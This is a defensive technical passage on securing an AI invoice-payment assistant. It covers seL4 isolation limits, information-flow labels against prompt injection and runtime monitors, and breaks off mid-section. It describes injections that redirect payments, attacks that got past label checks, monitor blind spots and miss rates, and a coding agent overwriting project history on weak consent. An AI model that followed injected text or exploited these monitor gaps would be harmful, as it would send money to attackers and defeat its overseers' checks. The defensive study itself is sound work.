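Many devices read and write memory directly, without going through the processor's page tables. Trustworthy Systems assumes that such devices are absent or behave properly, and says their drivers must be verified for the proof to still hold. Graphics processors, which run most language models, access memory this way. If the firm runs the Reader on a graphics processor in the same machine as the Payer, that processor and its driver become part of the trusted computing base. The firm could use an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which memory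 a device can reach, or run the models on a separate machine.

The seL4 Foundation says that version 17.0.0, released in 2026, fixed security problems in unverified configurations. The AI company Anthropic reported several of these problems. The Foundation says the release also followed an audit of the code in verified configurations that falls outside the proofs. The problems do not contradict the theorems, but they show that seL4 can still contain ordinary bugs when a firm installs it in an unverified configuration.

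### What proved isolation leaves open

Two modules can communicate through timing even if they share no memory. Murray and colleagues describe a program that makes a system call just before its time slice ends. The kernel finishes the call before it switches partitions, so the next partition starts late. A compromised Payer could send one bit per switch by either delaying it or not. With 100 switches a second and no noise, a 20-bit bank balance would leak in a fifth of a second. The confidentiality theorem does not rule this out, because its model has no detailed clock.

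Caches, which hold recently used data close to the processor, create similar leaks. The microkerneldude blog discusses GoFetch, an attack on Apple's M1 chips. The chip predicts which data a program will need, and treats any value that looks like a memory address as one. The attackers could recover bits of the secret key by feeding chosen data to an encryption program and measuring which parts of the cache changed.

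Heiser's group proposes a general defence called time protection. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the cache and, whenever it switches partitions, resets whatever it cannot divide. The group found that current processors offer no way to reset everything, although collaborators at ETH Zurich added a suitable instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor. In September 2026, the verification of time protection for seL4 was still in progress. AWS handles some timing leaks separately. In *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, it describes an encryption library with a formal proof that secrets have a negligible effect on its running time.

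A module can also cause harm by using up a shared resource. A Reader stuck in a loop might delay every payment. A version of seL4 called MCS lets the builder cap each module's processor time, for example at 2 out of every 10 microseconds. In March 2026, Heiser described this version as unverified. Proofcraft has since proved its functional correctness on RISC-V, and a proof for 64-bit Arm is to follow.

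Misconfiguration is a more ordinary danger, because the information-flow proof starts only after an initial program has created the partitions, handed out the tokens and removed itself. If that program mistakenly gives the Reader a token for the Payer's memory, even a correct kernel will let the Reader use it. The builder also has to keep all device interrupts except the timer's from reaching the partitions. Klein's team developed a small language for describing which component holds which tokens, so that software can set up the system from the same description that engineers analyse.

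Proved isolation does not stop the redirected payment, because the attacker's account number travels only through permitted channels. These channels can also carry more information than the builder expects. When the Planner sends the Payer a query about whether the balance covers an invoice and waits for the reply, information has to flow both ways. The kernel can limit which modules take part in that exchange, but it cannot control whether the Payer replies with a yes or with the exact balance.

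### What proofs cost, and how language models change this

Klein put the cost of the seL4 verification at about $700 per line of code for the whole project, or just under $350 for the kernel proof alone. For 8,700 lines, the totals are roughly $6 million and $3 million. Conventional certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, cost about $1,000 per line and gave weaker assurance. So the proof was good value for a kernel that many products can share, but few firms could justify the expense for an ordinary application.

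Language models may change this, because a proof checker can test their work automatically. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained AutoReal-Prover, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 explained steps from existing seL4 proofs, excluding the test theorems. The model had to write each complete proof without seeing how Isabelle responded to individual steps. It proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%). The best earlier result on seL4 was 27.06%, which GPT-4 achieved on a different selection of 340 theorems.

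However, Zhang and colleagues gave AutoReal-Prover the relevant definitions and the lemmas (smaller theorems) needed to prove each theorem. In a new project, somebody has to work out which lemmas to prove. The result is therefore better evidence that a model can maintain and extend an existing proof than that it can create one from scratch.

Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, estimate the cost of having models prove all of seL4. They count about 70,000 proof goals, or 140,000 if they include goals from earlier versions of the project. At $12.60 per goal, the model calls would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. This is below Klein's figure for human labour, but the estimate is weak. The price per goal is a different agent's average on other benchmarks, and that agent solved only 54% of the problems in one of them, a set of university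 competition problems. The estimate also leaves out the work of writing the specification and finding the invariants.

The price of proving each goal may fall quickly. Xu and colleagues built an agent that edits a proof as a tree, in which each step shows what remains to be proved, instead of as a text file. On problems that both agents solved, an agent from Amazon cost 2.3 to 4.7 times as much. Xu and colleagues' agent also proved 89.2% of the goals in a benchmark drawn from program verification.

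General coding agents are now good at proving lemmas too. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave lemmas to Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. Their system, Aria, checked each attempt with the proof assistant Coq and returned any errors, and the agent had up to 30 tries per lemma. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run in parallel and share memory, and all 217 lemmas in a verification of parts of Rust's standard library. Amazon used Iris for its engine's locks, so these proofs are close to the work that a verified hypervisor requires.

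Again, people had chosen and stated the lemmas. Iris has also been public since 2015, so the model may have seen many of the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the agent on 72 lemmas that nobody had ported from Coq to Lean. The agent proved all of them, although human proofs in Coq already existed.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

It is safe to accept a proof from an unreliable author if a proof checker verifies it, because the checker rejects any step that does not follow. But it only checks the statement it receives, so Aria also forbids the agent from marking a lemma as admitted without proof, adding an axiom that assumes the result, or deleting or altering the lemma it was asked to prove.

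These checks protect a statement that somebody has already judged to be right. If an agent also writes the specification, the specification gap returns. In Heiser's sorting example, suppose the specification requires only that the output is in order and has the right length. A function could satisfy it by ignoring the numbers in its input and returning 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a checker would accept the proof. Also requiring every number in the output to occur in the input is still not enough, because the function could then turn the list 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1.

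Making proofs easier to write does not remove the need for human review. People can trust seL4's 165,000 handwritten lines of proof without reading them, but they still have to read its 4,900-line specification, the isolation theorems and the list of assumptions, and decide whether these describe the system they want.

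## Tracking information flow between models and tools

Label tracking can enforce distinctions that a kernel cannot make, such as the one between an account balance and a yes-or-no answer about it. A gate in front of each tool checks the data's labels before allowing a call. The gates work at run time, but the builder can prove in advance that the checking rule holds for every plan a model might write.

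### What the two-model split achieves without labels

Most label-tracking agents build on the dual-LLM pattern, in which the Planner never reads untrusted text and the Reader has no tools. Garby and colleagues worked out how many attacks this split should stop without any labels. They used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, and considered each pairing of 16 ordinary tasks with 9 attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the task. For example, if the user asks only for a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment that an injection could redirect. In the other 47 pairs, the plan may already include the calls the attacker needs, as when the user asks to pay an invoice and malicious text in it changes the recipient.

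The split also fails if the plan lets the text determine the tool calls. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs of CaMeL with its label checks off, the planning model wrote a loop that could call each tool if the file contained an instruction to do so. Whoever wrote the file could then choose the tool calls, even though the planning model never read the file.

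### The invoice assistant, label by label

Suppose each value has two labels, one for secrecy (public or secret) and one for trust (trusted or untrusted). *SPA* sets out a typical set of rules:

- A value that depends on several others is secret if any of them is secret, and trusted only if all of them are.
- The Reader's output follows the same rule, so a model cannot make untrusted text trusted by summarising it.
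- A step inside a branch also inherits the labels of the condition.
- Each tool has a limit on how secret its inputs may be and how little trust they may have.
- Each tool also has a fixed label for its results, which combines with the labels of its inputs. A mailbox returns strangers' text even when the request to open it is trusted.

An employee asks the assistant to pay today's invoice if the balance covers it, and then to mail a confirmation. The request is public and trusted. The Payer accepts only trusted data, which may be secret, and the mail tool accepts only public data.

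| Step | Depends on | Label | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the invoice | the request | public, untrusted | allows it |
| 2. Reader extracts amount and account | step 1 | public, untrusted | none, as the Reader has no tools |
| 3. Fetch the balance | the request | secret, trusted | allows it |
| 4. Does the balance cover the amount? | steps 2 and 3 | secret, untrusted | none |
| 5. If so, pay the account | steps 2 and 4 | secret, untrusted | refuses, as the data is untrusted |
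| 6. If so, mail a confirmation | step 4 | secret, untrusted | refuses, as the data is secret |

Both refusals are reasonable, since the account might belong to an attacker and the confirmation would reveal to the supplier that the balance covers the invoice. But every invoice comes from outside the firm, so these rules prevent the assistant from ever paying one.

The supplier register is trusted, but an account looked up in it is still untrusted because the invoice determined which entry the program looked up. The firm therefore has to write exceptions. The program could endorse the account if it is in the register and the amount if it matches the purchase order. Step 4 would then be secret but trusted, and the payment would go through. To send the confirmation, the program would also have to declassify the answer in step 4.

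### Three label trackers and their proofs

In CaMeL, the planning model writes a program, and an interpreter runs it and tracks labels on each value. According to *SPA*, these labels record where the value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for them. A firm could therefore let each supplier receive only its own invoice data. A label that just marks data as secret cannot express this rule. But the protection depends on people writing every policy correctly.

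FIDES works with an agent whose planner chooses one tool call at a time and sees results as it goes. It keeps a label for the planner's context that combines the labels of everything the planner has seen. It checks each call against this label and the labels of the call's arguments. To protect the context, FIDES can hide a value from the planner and let a quarantined model answer questions about that value.

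LLMbda is a small programming language based on the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions. It adds commands for prompting a model, copying or clearing a conversation, checking labels and running code that a model writes. Garby and colleagues, who designed LLMbda, describe the guarantees of the three systems as follows:

| System | Proved | For which programs | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
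| CaMeL | no comparable soundness theorem | none | its developers call formalisation a task for further work |
| FIDES | noninterference, but a weaker property for secrets | one agent loop, with any tools | secrets that leak through branches; random variation in the model's replies |
| LLMbda | probabilistic noninterference, apart from leaks through runs that fail to finish | every program in the language, including code a model writes | harm from data the program endorses; tools outside the program |

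The LLMbda proof constructs the shared distribution that its version of noninterference requires, using an imaginary way of running the program. As soon as a computation's label becomes secret, the imaginary run skips it and continues with an empty value. It therefore never uses the balance, and its outputs have the same distribution ω whether the firm has 3,000 or 90,000 euros. Skipping a computation can never stop a run that would have finished, so for every output x that the supplier can see:

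Pr(x | balance 3,000) ≤ ω(x) and Pr(x | balance 90,000) ≤ ω(x)

The total probability under ω is at most 1, so ω meets the definition. The argument also applies to code that a model writes during the run. Such code starts with the label of the conversation it came from, so the results of any code the model writes because of a malicious invoice are untrusted.

The interpreter for LLMbda is a Lean function that also serves as the agent's harness, the program that calls the model and carries out its plan. Garby and colleagues proved that the interpreter produces each outcome with exactly the probability the language assigns to it, so security theorems about the language also apply to the software that runs the agent. They believe this is the first agent harness with machine-checked security theorems about the program that actually runs. The proof assumes that each model reply is an independent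 draw from a fixed distribution for that conversation. It does not cover the code that contacts the model over the network, and somebody still has to label the data sources correctly and put checks in front of the sensitive tools.

Exceptions limit the guarantee further. The theorem protects secrets if a program only endorses untrusted data, and it protects trusted data if a program only declassifies secrets. It does not apply to programs that do both, such as the repaired invoice plan. The firm could avoid the declassification by mailing an acknowledgement before the assistant looks at the balance.

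Besides the leaks through the branch not taken and the retry loop, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treats untrusted text as trusted once the program inserts it into a string. CaMeL's developers knew that error messages could carry data from one attempt to the next, and they censor the messages, but without a formal guarantee. Any tracker whose rules exist only as code could have the same kind of gap.

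Labels also need tools with a clear meaning, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out for both CaMeL and FIDES. The firm can write a useful policy for "pay this amount to this account", but not for an agent whose only tools are mouse clicks and keystrokes in a web browser. The ceLLMate system addresses this by checking the messages the browser sends to the website, which show what a click does.

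### Why labels spread through a model

Labelling rules can follow each operation in ordinary code, but not inside a model call. As Štorek, Holzer and colleagues point out in *GIF* (2026), any token in the prompt may influence any token in the reply. A sound rule therefore has to give the whole reply every label in the prompt.

Suppose the Planner reads one invoice in a conversation that lasts all day. Every later reply then counts as untrusted, and the Payer refuses every payment until the conversation ends. If the Planner also reads the balance, every later reply counts as secret too, and the assistant can no longer send mail. Most of those replies may have nothing to do with the invoice or the balance, but the rule provides no way to distinguish them from the ones that do.

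Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe the problem for labels that consist of a set R of permitted readers and a trust level t. When an agent with the label (R, t) reads a document with the label (R′, t′), its new label is:

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

The agent can lose readers and trust in this way but never regain them. With n possible readers and k trust levels, its label can change at most n + k − 1 times. For 20 employees and two trust levels, that is 21 changes, but a single document that only one employee may read can remove 19 readers at once. They also prove that if a gate refuses a call because of a reader or trust requirement, reading more data can never make the call acceptable, so the agent needs some other way to proceed.

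### Separate conversations and plans made first

The simplest way to stop the labels from spreading is to use more than one conversation. LLMbda's fork command copies the current conversation, runs a task in the copy and then discards the copy. The firm could explain the invoice format to the Reader once and fork the conversation for each invoice. The fields would still be untrusted, but the main conversation would keep its label, and the text of one invoice could not affect how the Reader handles the next. To keep the main conversation's contents from the Reader, the program can clear the copy before running the task. A builder can therefore write the dual-LLM pattern in a few lines of code and change it for a particular task, instead of making it a fixed part of the architecture.

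If a plan fails on real data, the error message may contain untrusted text, so a model that reads it before retrying would produce an untrusted plan. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose model first tests its plan on an artificial bank account and files, which are trusted because no outsider wrote their contents. The model corrects the plan until it works there, before the agent runs it on the real data. This also reduces the risk that the agent stops halfway, starts again and pays an invoice twice.

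*SPA* calls the planning model only once per request, before any tool runs. The model must write the whole plan in a small language with six kinds of step: use a tool, call the quarantined model, retrieve a stored result, branch, loop, or show something to the user. A checker then works out the labels for both sides of every branch. It would reject the invoice plan at step 5, before the assistant had fetched anything. SPA never gives the planning model the reason for a rejection, because that feedback could help it find a harmful plan that passes. Checking the whole plan in advance is stricter than checking at run time, although the paper supports the rules with tests, not a soundness theorem.

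An assistant can restore the labels on results it stored during earlier tasks. In *SPA*'s example, a user asks an agent to save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. If the planning model sees the stored text on Tuesday, an injection in the invoice can influence the new plan. SPA therefore shows the planning model only a description of each stored result, such as its format and purpose, and restores the original labels when a plan retrieves the content. When an earlier step had stored the result a later plan needed, the plan still retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with label checks, compared with 95.4% without them.

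### Finding another way after a refusal

Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA for agents that cannot plan everything in advance. When a gate refuses a call, the agent receives a list of registered ways to make the call acceptable. These may include completing a required earlier step, getting approval for this exact call, or passing the data through a trusted filter that removes secrets. The agent can also read risky material in a child branch, which is a temporary copy of its conversation.

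For the invoice assistant, the parent conversation would first limit the child's answer to, for example, one of the 200 accounts in the register and a whole number of euros up to 50,000. The child starts with the parent's label and becomes untrusted when it reads the invoice. APPA checks that the answer has the permitted form, passes it to the parent and discards the child. An answer can pass this check and still be wrong, since a hostile invoice could cause the child to choose the wrong supplier from the register. The firm has to decide whether to treat answers of the right form as trusted, and that decision becomes part of the trusted computing base.

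Before allowing a call, APPA also calculates the label the agent would have after it. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. In one test scenario, a tool reads a confidential ledger and mails it to an outside recipient. A gate that checked only the agent's current label would allow the call and detect the confidential data only after the mail had been sent.

Many firms have unlabelled tools. APPA labels their results "unknown" and lets the agent work with them until a gate requires more information. A registered procedure can then assign a label within fixed limits. If no such procedure exists, the gate blocks the call.

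Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a running child branch cannot change its parent's label, that each approval applies to only one call, and that a model cannot forge an approval even if an attacker controls its whole prompt. They say these guarantees are "not general noninterference", because authorised releases may still reveal secrets. Discarding a child branch does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending mail.

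### Measuring the flow through a model call

Štorek and colleagues try to measure how much each part of a prompt influences the reply, so that a system need not treat every part the same way. A model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, GIF, estimates how much a slight change to the embeddings of one passage would alter the probabilities for the next token.

The alteration U is random noise with variance τ in every direction, and Y is the next token. The flow is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is the number of bits that seeing Y reveals about U on average. Calculating it exactly would take too long for a large model, so GIF uses an approximation:

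GIF = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

Each λᵢ measures how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to changes in one direction. If only one direction matters and τλ is 3, the flow is ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit. In one example, an applicant's CV contained an instruction to recommend them at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributed 82 bits of flow to the injected passage, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

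Štorek and colleagues call the measure locally sound and proved in Lean that:

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ, so the theorem covers very small random changes to one passage in one fixed prompt. It assumes that the model responds smoothly to these changes, and the Lean proof does not show that any deployed model meets this assumption. The theorem does not bound the error for a particular τ. It does not cover an attacker who replaces whole sentences, since that is a large change to the embeddings.

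A passage with a low score may therefore still have influenced the output. Suppose an invoice leads the Reader to assign almost all probability to 7 as the next digit of the account number. A slight change to the embeddings would barely alter that probability, so the λᵢ would be close to 0, even though the invoice determined the digit. This problem may matter less in practice, because Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect recall of policy violations on three benchmarks with six open-weight models. Scores from a small model also helped find strong influences in models up to 200 times larger. But in GIF a separate classifier, which can be another language model, makes the final decision, so GIF works more like a detector than a gate with a proven guarantee.

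### Security and utility together

A security result means little unless one also knows how many tasks the agent completed. Each team tested its own system, and Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL for comparison:

| System and benchmark | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks | Successful attacks with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo banking | 67% to 71% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 completed runs |
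| Randori in LLMbda, AgentDojo banking | – | 65% to 75% | 2 of 1,296 |
| SPA, all of AgentDojo | 53% | 29% | 0 of 949 |
| APPA, AgentThreatBench | – | 64.2% to 76.7% | 0 of 720 |
| APPA, Bench-Corp | 90% to 92.5% | 87% to 91% | 0 of 600 |

The completion rates are for runs without attacks, except for APPA, whose benchmarks score both in the same runs. The checks cut the number of completed tasks nearly in half for CaMeL and SPA. Garby and colleagues report a similar drop for TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules in the programming language Haskell. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 AgentDojo tasks for the messaging service Slack without its policies and 8 with them. In the SPA test, the label check rejected about 53% of runs, typically because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data, as the invoice plan does.

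Label checks added little security on AgentDojo. With the checks off, only 5 attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs of CaMeL, and 4 in 949 runs of SPA. The two-model split explains part of this, but the attacks may also be too easy. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their evaluation after finding that frontier models resist its injections without any defence. The benchmark can therefore show the drawbacks of label checks but gives little evidence of what they prevent. Their main benefit is a guarantee against attacks outside the benchmark, but neither CaMeL nor SPA has a soundness theorem to support such a guarantee.

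Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on. Randori benefits from endorsement, which lets the planning model decide, before it sees any outside data, which untrusted values to accept. Without endorsement, successes fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 attempts (three at each of 16 tasks) with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. The margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the difference between Randori and CaMeL without checks could be chance.

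APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 guarded episodes, but this does not establish a rate of zero. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows, versions with permissive policies completed only slightly more tasks but let 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeed, so these attacks were not too easy to block. With one of the models, APPA completed 88% of the workflows with all its ways around refusals, but only 56.5% without child branches and 35% without suggested remedies. It also did much better than two versions of FIDES that the team configured, but their policies left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as the exact recipient of a message, so this comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself.

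Both successful attacks on Randori used the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planning model had endorsed the file's contents in advance, so the labels did not block the payment. Removing endorsement blocks the attack but also prevents the agent from doing the task with an unaltered file. The CaMeL paper reports a successful attack of the same type and places it outside its threat model. That exclusion is harder to justify for the invoice assistant, because an invoice is an outside document that requests a payment.

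## Detecting boundary violations at run time

In both successful attacks on Randori, the wrong payment went out even though the label checks worked as designed. To catch such a payment, the firm has to judge the payment itself while the assistant is running. It must decide where to place a monitor, whether to make it a gate or a detector, and whether to use fixed rules or a trained classifier. These choices determine how many violations the monitor misses and how many harmless actions it flags.

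### Where a monitor can look

The tool call is the easiest place to observe an agent. Every payment request passes through ordinary software to the Payer in a structured form, with an amount and an account. A monitor there can read the whole request before any money moves, but not the Planner's reasons for making it. Only those running a model can see its activations, and a firm that rents the model over a network may not see its written reasoning either.

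*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) places checks at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. Besides allowing or denying an action, the checks can pause the agent, escalate to a human, narrow the agent's permissions, or modify, defer or roll back the call. They also consider earlier steps in the session, which is necessary to enforce a rule such as "no mail after reading the balance". Tallam argues for the design's guarantees but does not prove them formally, and has tested the decision-making component but not the full system on live agents.

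Monitoring every part of a system takes a lot of resources. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, recommend listing the paths that data takes through the system and monitoring only those where a requirement is at risk. They also note that people usually can't specify exactly what a failure inside a neural network looks like, so the monitor measures a surrogate, such as how much an input differs from the training data. Such a monitor could flag a harmless invoice because its layout is unfamiliar and miss a forged one in the usual layout. The paper also reports that other researchers have contested the reported accuracy of many detectors for adversarial attacks.

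### What a log cannot show

Many monitors check a trace, which is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a trace checker they built at the company AlphaBitCore. For every action with a lasting effect, it looks for an earlier signed permission that covers the action. It also checks that no effect follows a refusal and that nobody has altered the record. They proved that if the gate and the recorder are themselves intact, a misleading trace can pass only if somebody breaks the cryptography or one of these assumptions fails:

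- The trace contains every effect.
- Each step declares everything it depended on.
- The recorder's clock never runs backwards.

The checker cannot detect an undeclared dependency from the trace. Suppose the record of a payment lists the purchase order and the supplier register as its inputs, but the program also read a temporary file left over from another invoice. Every declared input matches the record, so the trace passes, even though untrusted text from that file influenced the payment.

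The firm has more control over missing effects. It can give the bank credential to the Payer alone and program the Payer to pay only after the recorder confirms that it has stored the request. A payment can then be missing from the trace only if the credential leaks.

The checker rejected every faulty trace in 10,000 trials of each type of attack. Rhodes and Kang say these results "confirm the mechanism, not a security property", because no simulated attacker could forge a signature. Their prototype ran on one machine and added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution.

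### Gates with fixed rules

A gate checks an action before it happens, so it can use only the information available at that point. A detector can also use later evidence, such as a bank statement showing a payment, but by then the payment has been made. A gate is therefore better when a rule is clear enough to check in advance.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured what simple gates achieve on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The agent receives a written policy, but the booking tools do not enforce it. If the agent asks to cancel a ticket that the policy forbids it to cancel, the tool does so and reports no error. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

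The team wrote four gates as short Python functions. Each takes the name of a tool, the arguments of the call and the current database, and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The gates call no model and change no data. They block forbidden cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent has not yet read. Each agent attempted all 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without them, and the team then repeated the GPT-4o mini test with 15 attempts per task:

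| | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, successful runs | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeat test | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, tasks solved all five times | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, successful runs | 61.2% | 71.6% |

In the first GPT-4o mini test, 25 of the 31 extra successes came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 could have been due to chance. The GPT-5.2 result is less certain, because nobody has repeated it and its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

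Reddy and colleagues also checked the individual gates, including a fifth that they left out of the main test. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's own solution avoided the call too:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Change to an unread record | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Basic-economy tickets (left out) | 18 | 15 (83%) |
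| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, but it can still be wrong most of the time, as the baggage gate shows. When the team removed each of the five gates in turn, only removing the cancellation gate reduced success. The audit covers only blocked calls, so it does not show how many forbidden calls got past the gates.

The cancellation gate was especially useful when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16. The gate reads the booking record and ignores the customer's claims. A register check in front of the Payer would likewise ignore a change of bank stated on an invoice.

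An agent can still fail the task after a gate blocks its action. On one task, the agent kept running into the same rejection and failed all five times. Gates also added nothing in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes. Success there fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because of a bug in a gate, and the difference could be chance. If the firm can change the Payer, it should put the rule there.

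The airline results come from a single set of tasks, which the team used both to develop the gates and to test them. The method also works only for rules that software can check from the call and the database. It can check whether an account is in the register, for example, but not whether a message hints at the balance.

### Trained classifiers

To judge a hint, the firm needs a person or a trained classifier, and either will make mistakes, by missing violations or by flagging harmless actions (false alarms). *Parallax* (2026) shows how strongly false alarms can depend on the training data. The system's fixed rules blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files and sending mail. When a classifier also checked every type of action, the system blocked 18 of the 50. The classifier caused 14 of these errors because its developers had trained it on the text of prompt injections,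 which looks different from an agent's actions.

*Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for web applications. Its detector caught every unauthorised request in the benchmark but flagged 33.65% of the authorised ones. A fixed list of allowed requests raised fewer false alarms but missed more violations.

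Permissions are difficult to judge because the same action can be right in one context and wrong in another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests language models on this by varying the authorisation within each scenario. On 24 linked pairs of cases, one model judged both cases correctly in only 4 pairs, while two others managed 20 and 23. Another model, PolicyGuard, gave no valid verdict on 67 of 160 inputs. The builder has to decide in advance what a gate does when it has no valid verdict. If one of Reddy and colleagues' gates crashes, the call goes ahead, whereas Tallam's design refuses any action that the checks have not approved, which is clearly safer for payments.

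Anthropic has published error rates for a classifier in daily use. Claude Code normally asks its user to approve commands, but its auto mode replaces most of these requests with automated decisions. According to Anthropic's 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read data run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a language model that decides whether the user authorised them.

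This classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could mislead the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they could contain prompt injections. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

A quick yes-or-no check comes first, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it objects, the model reasons at length about the same action and makes the final decision:

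| | Quick check alone | Complete gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning removes about 95% of the false alarms but also allows some dangerous actions that the quick check had stopped. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate, since about 9 misses in 52 are consistent with a true rate from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a request to clean up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

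*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, describes an outside test that found much higher error rates than Anthropic did. Across 253 actions, auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 19.8% of the others. Some of the missed actions never go to the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among unauthorised actions that do. The test's scenarios systematically varied how much a command could affect and how risky it was, while Anthropic's 52 cases came from its employees' sessions. A second-hand account deserves less weight than Anthropic's own data, but the gap suggests that miss rates depend heavily on the choice of cases.

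People may be worse than automated monitors at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the usual approval requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. But the study is consistent with Anthropic's usage data, in which users approve 97% of approval requests.

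A detector's accuracy can also fall when the firm switches to a new model, so the firm has to measure the error rates again after each change.

### When violations are rare

Suppose one in 100,000 of the invoice assistant's actions is a violation. The firm installs a detector that catches 95% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions. With 10,000 actions a day, it can expect:

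- violations: 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days
- violations caught: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 a day
- false alarms: 9,999.9 × 0.01 ≈ 100 a day

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes more than eight hours a day, and the experiment with paid testers suggests that the reviewer would soon approve nearly everything.

In general, if p is the share of actions that are violations, r the share of violations caught and f the false-alarm rate, then:

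share of alarms that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, a better catch rate barely helps. Catching every violation would only improve the share from 1 in 1,050 to 1 in 1,000. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.4% | 40 | 1 in 420 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 in 12 |
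| 0.001% | 0.1 | 1 in 2 |

If the firm wants one alarm in ten to be real, it needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.009%. Auto mode's rate is 0.4%, more than 40 times as high. This problem can be hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many violations. The scores in *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning* imply that about 40% of its detector's alarms were correct. At the firm's rate of violations, a detector with the same error rates would be correct in about one alarm in 34,000.

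A gate can tolerate more false alarms than a detector that alerts people, because the agent can often handle a refusal by itself. In auto mode, a false alarm usually causes only one retry, and a human has to step in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. This limit matters because each retry gives a hijacked agent another attempt.

The firm can also send fewer actions to the classifier. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 daily actions are payments to recently added accounts, and all the violations are among them. A false-alarm rate of 1% then produces three false alarms a day, and one alarm in 33 is real. Requiring two detectors to agree could help even more. If each flags 1% of harmless actions and their errors are independent, they both flag the same harmless action 0.01% of the time, and together they still catch 90% of violations. But two language models trained on similar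 text probably share many errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

All these figures are based on a steady rate of violations. An attack may cause hundreds in an hour, and most alarms could then be real. A sudden jump in alarms is therefore worth investigating even when a single alarm is not.

### What a test without failures establishes

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

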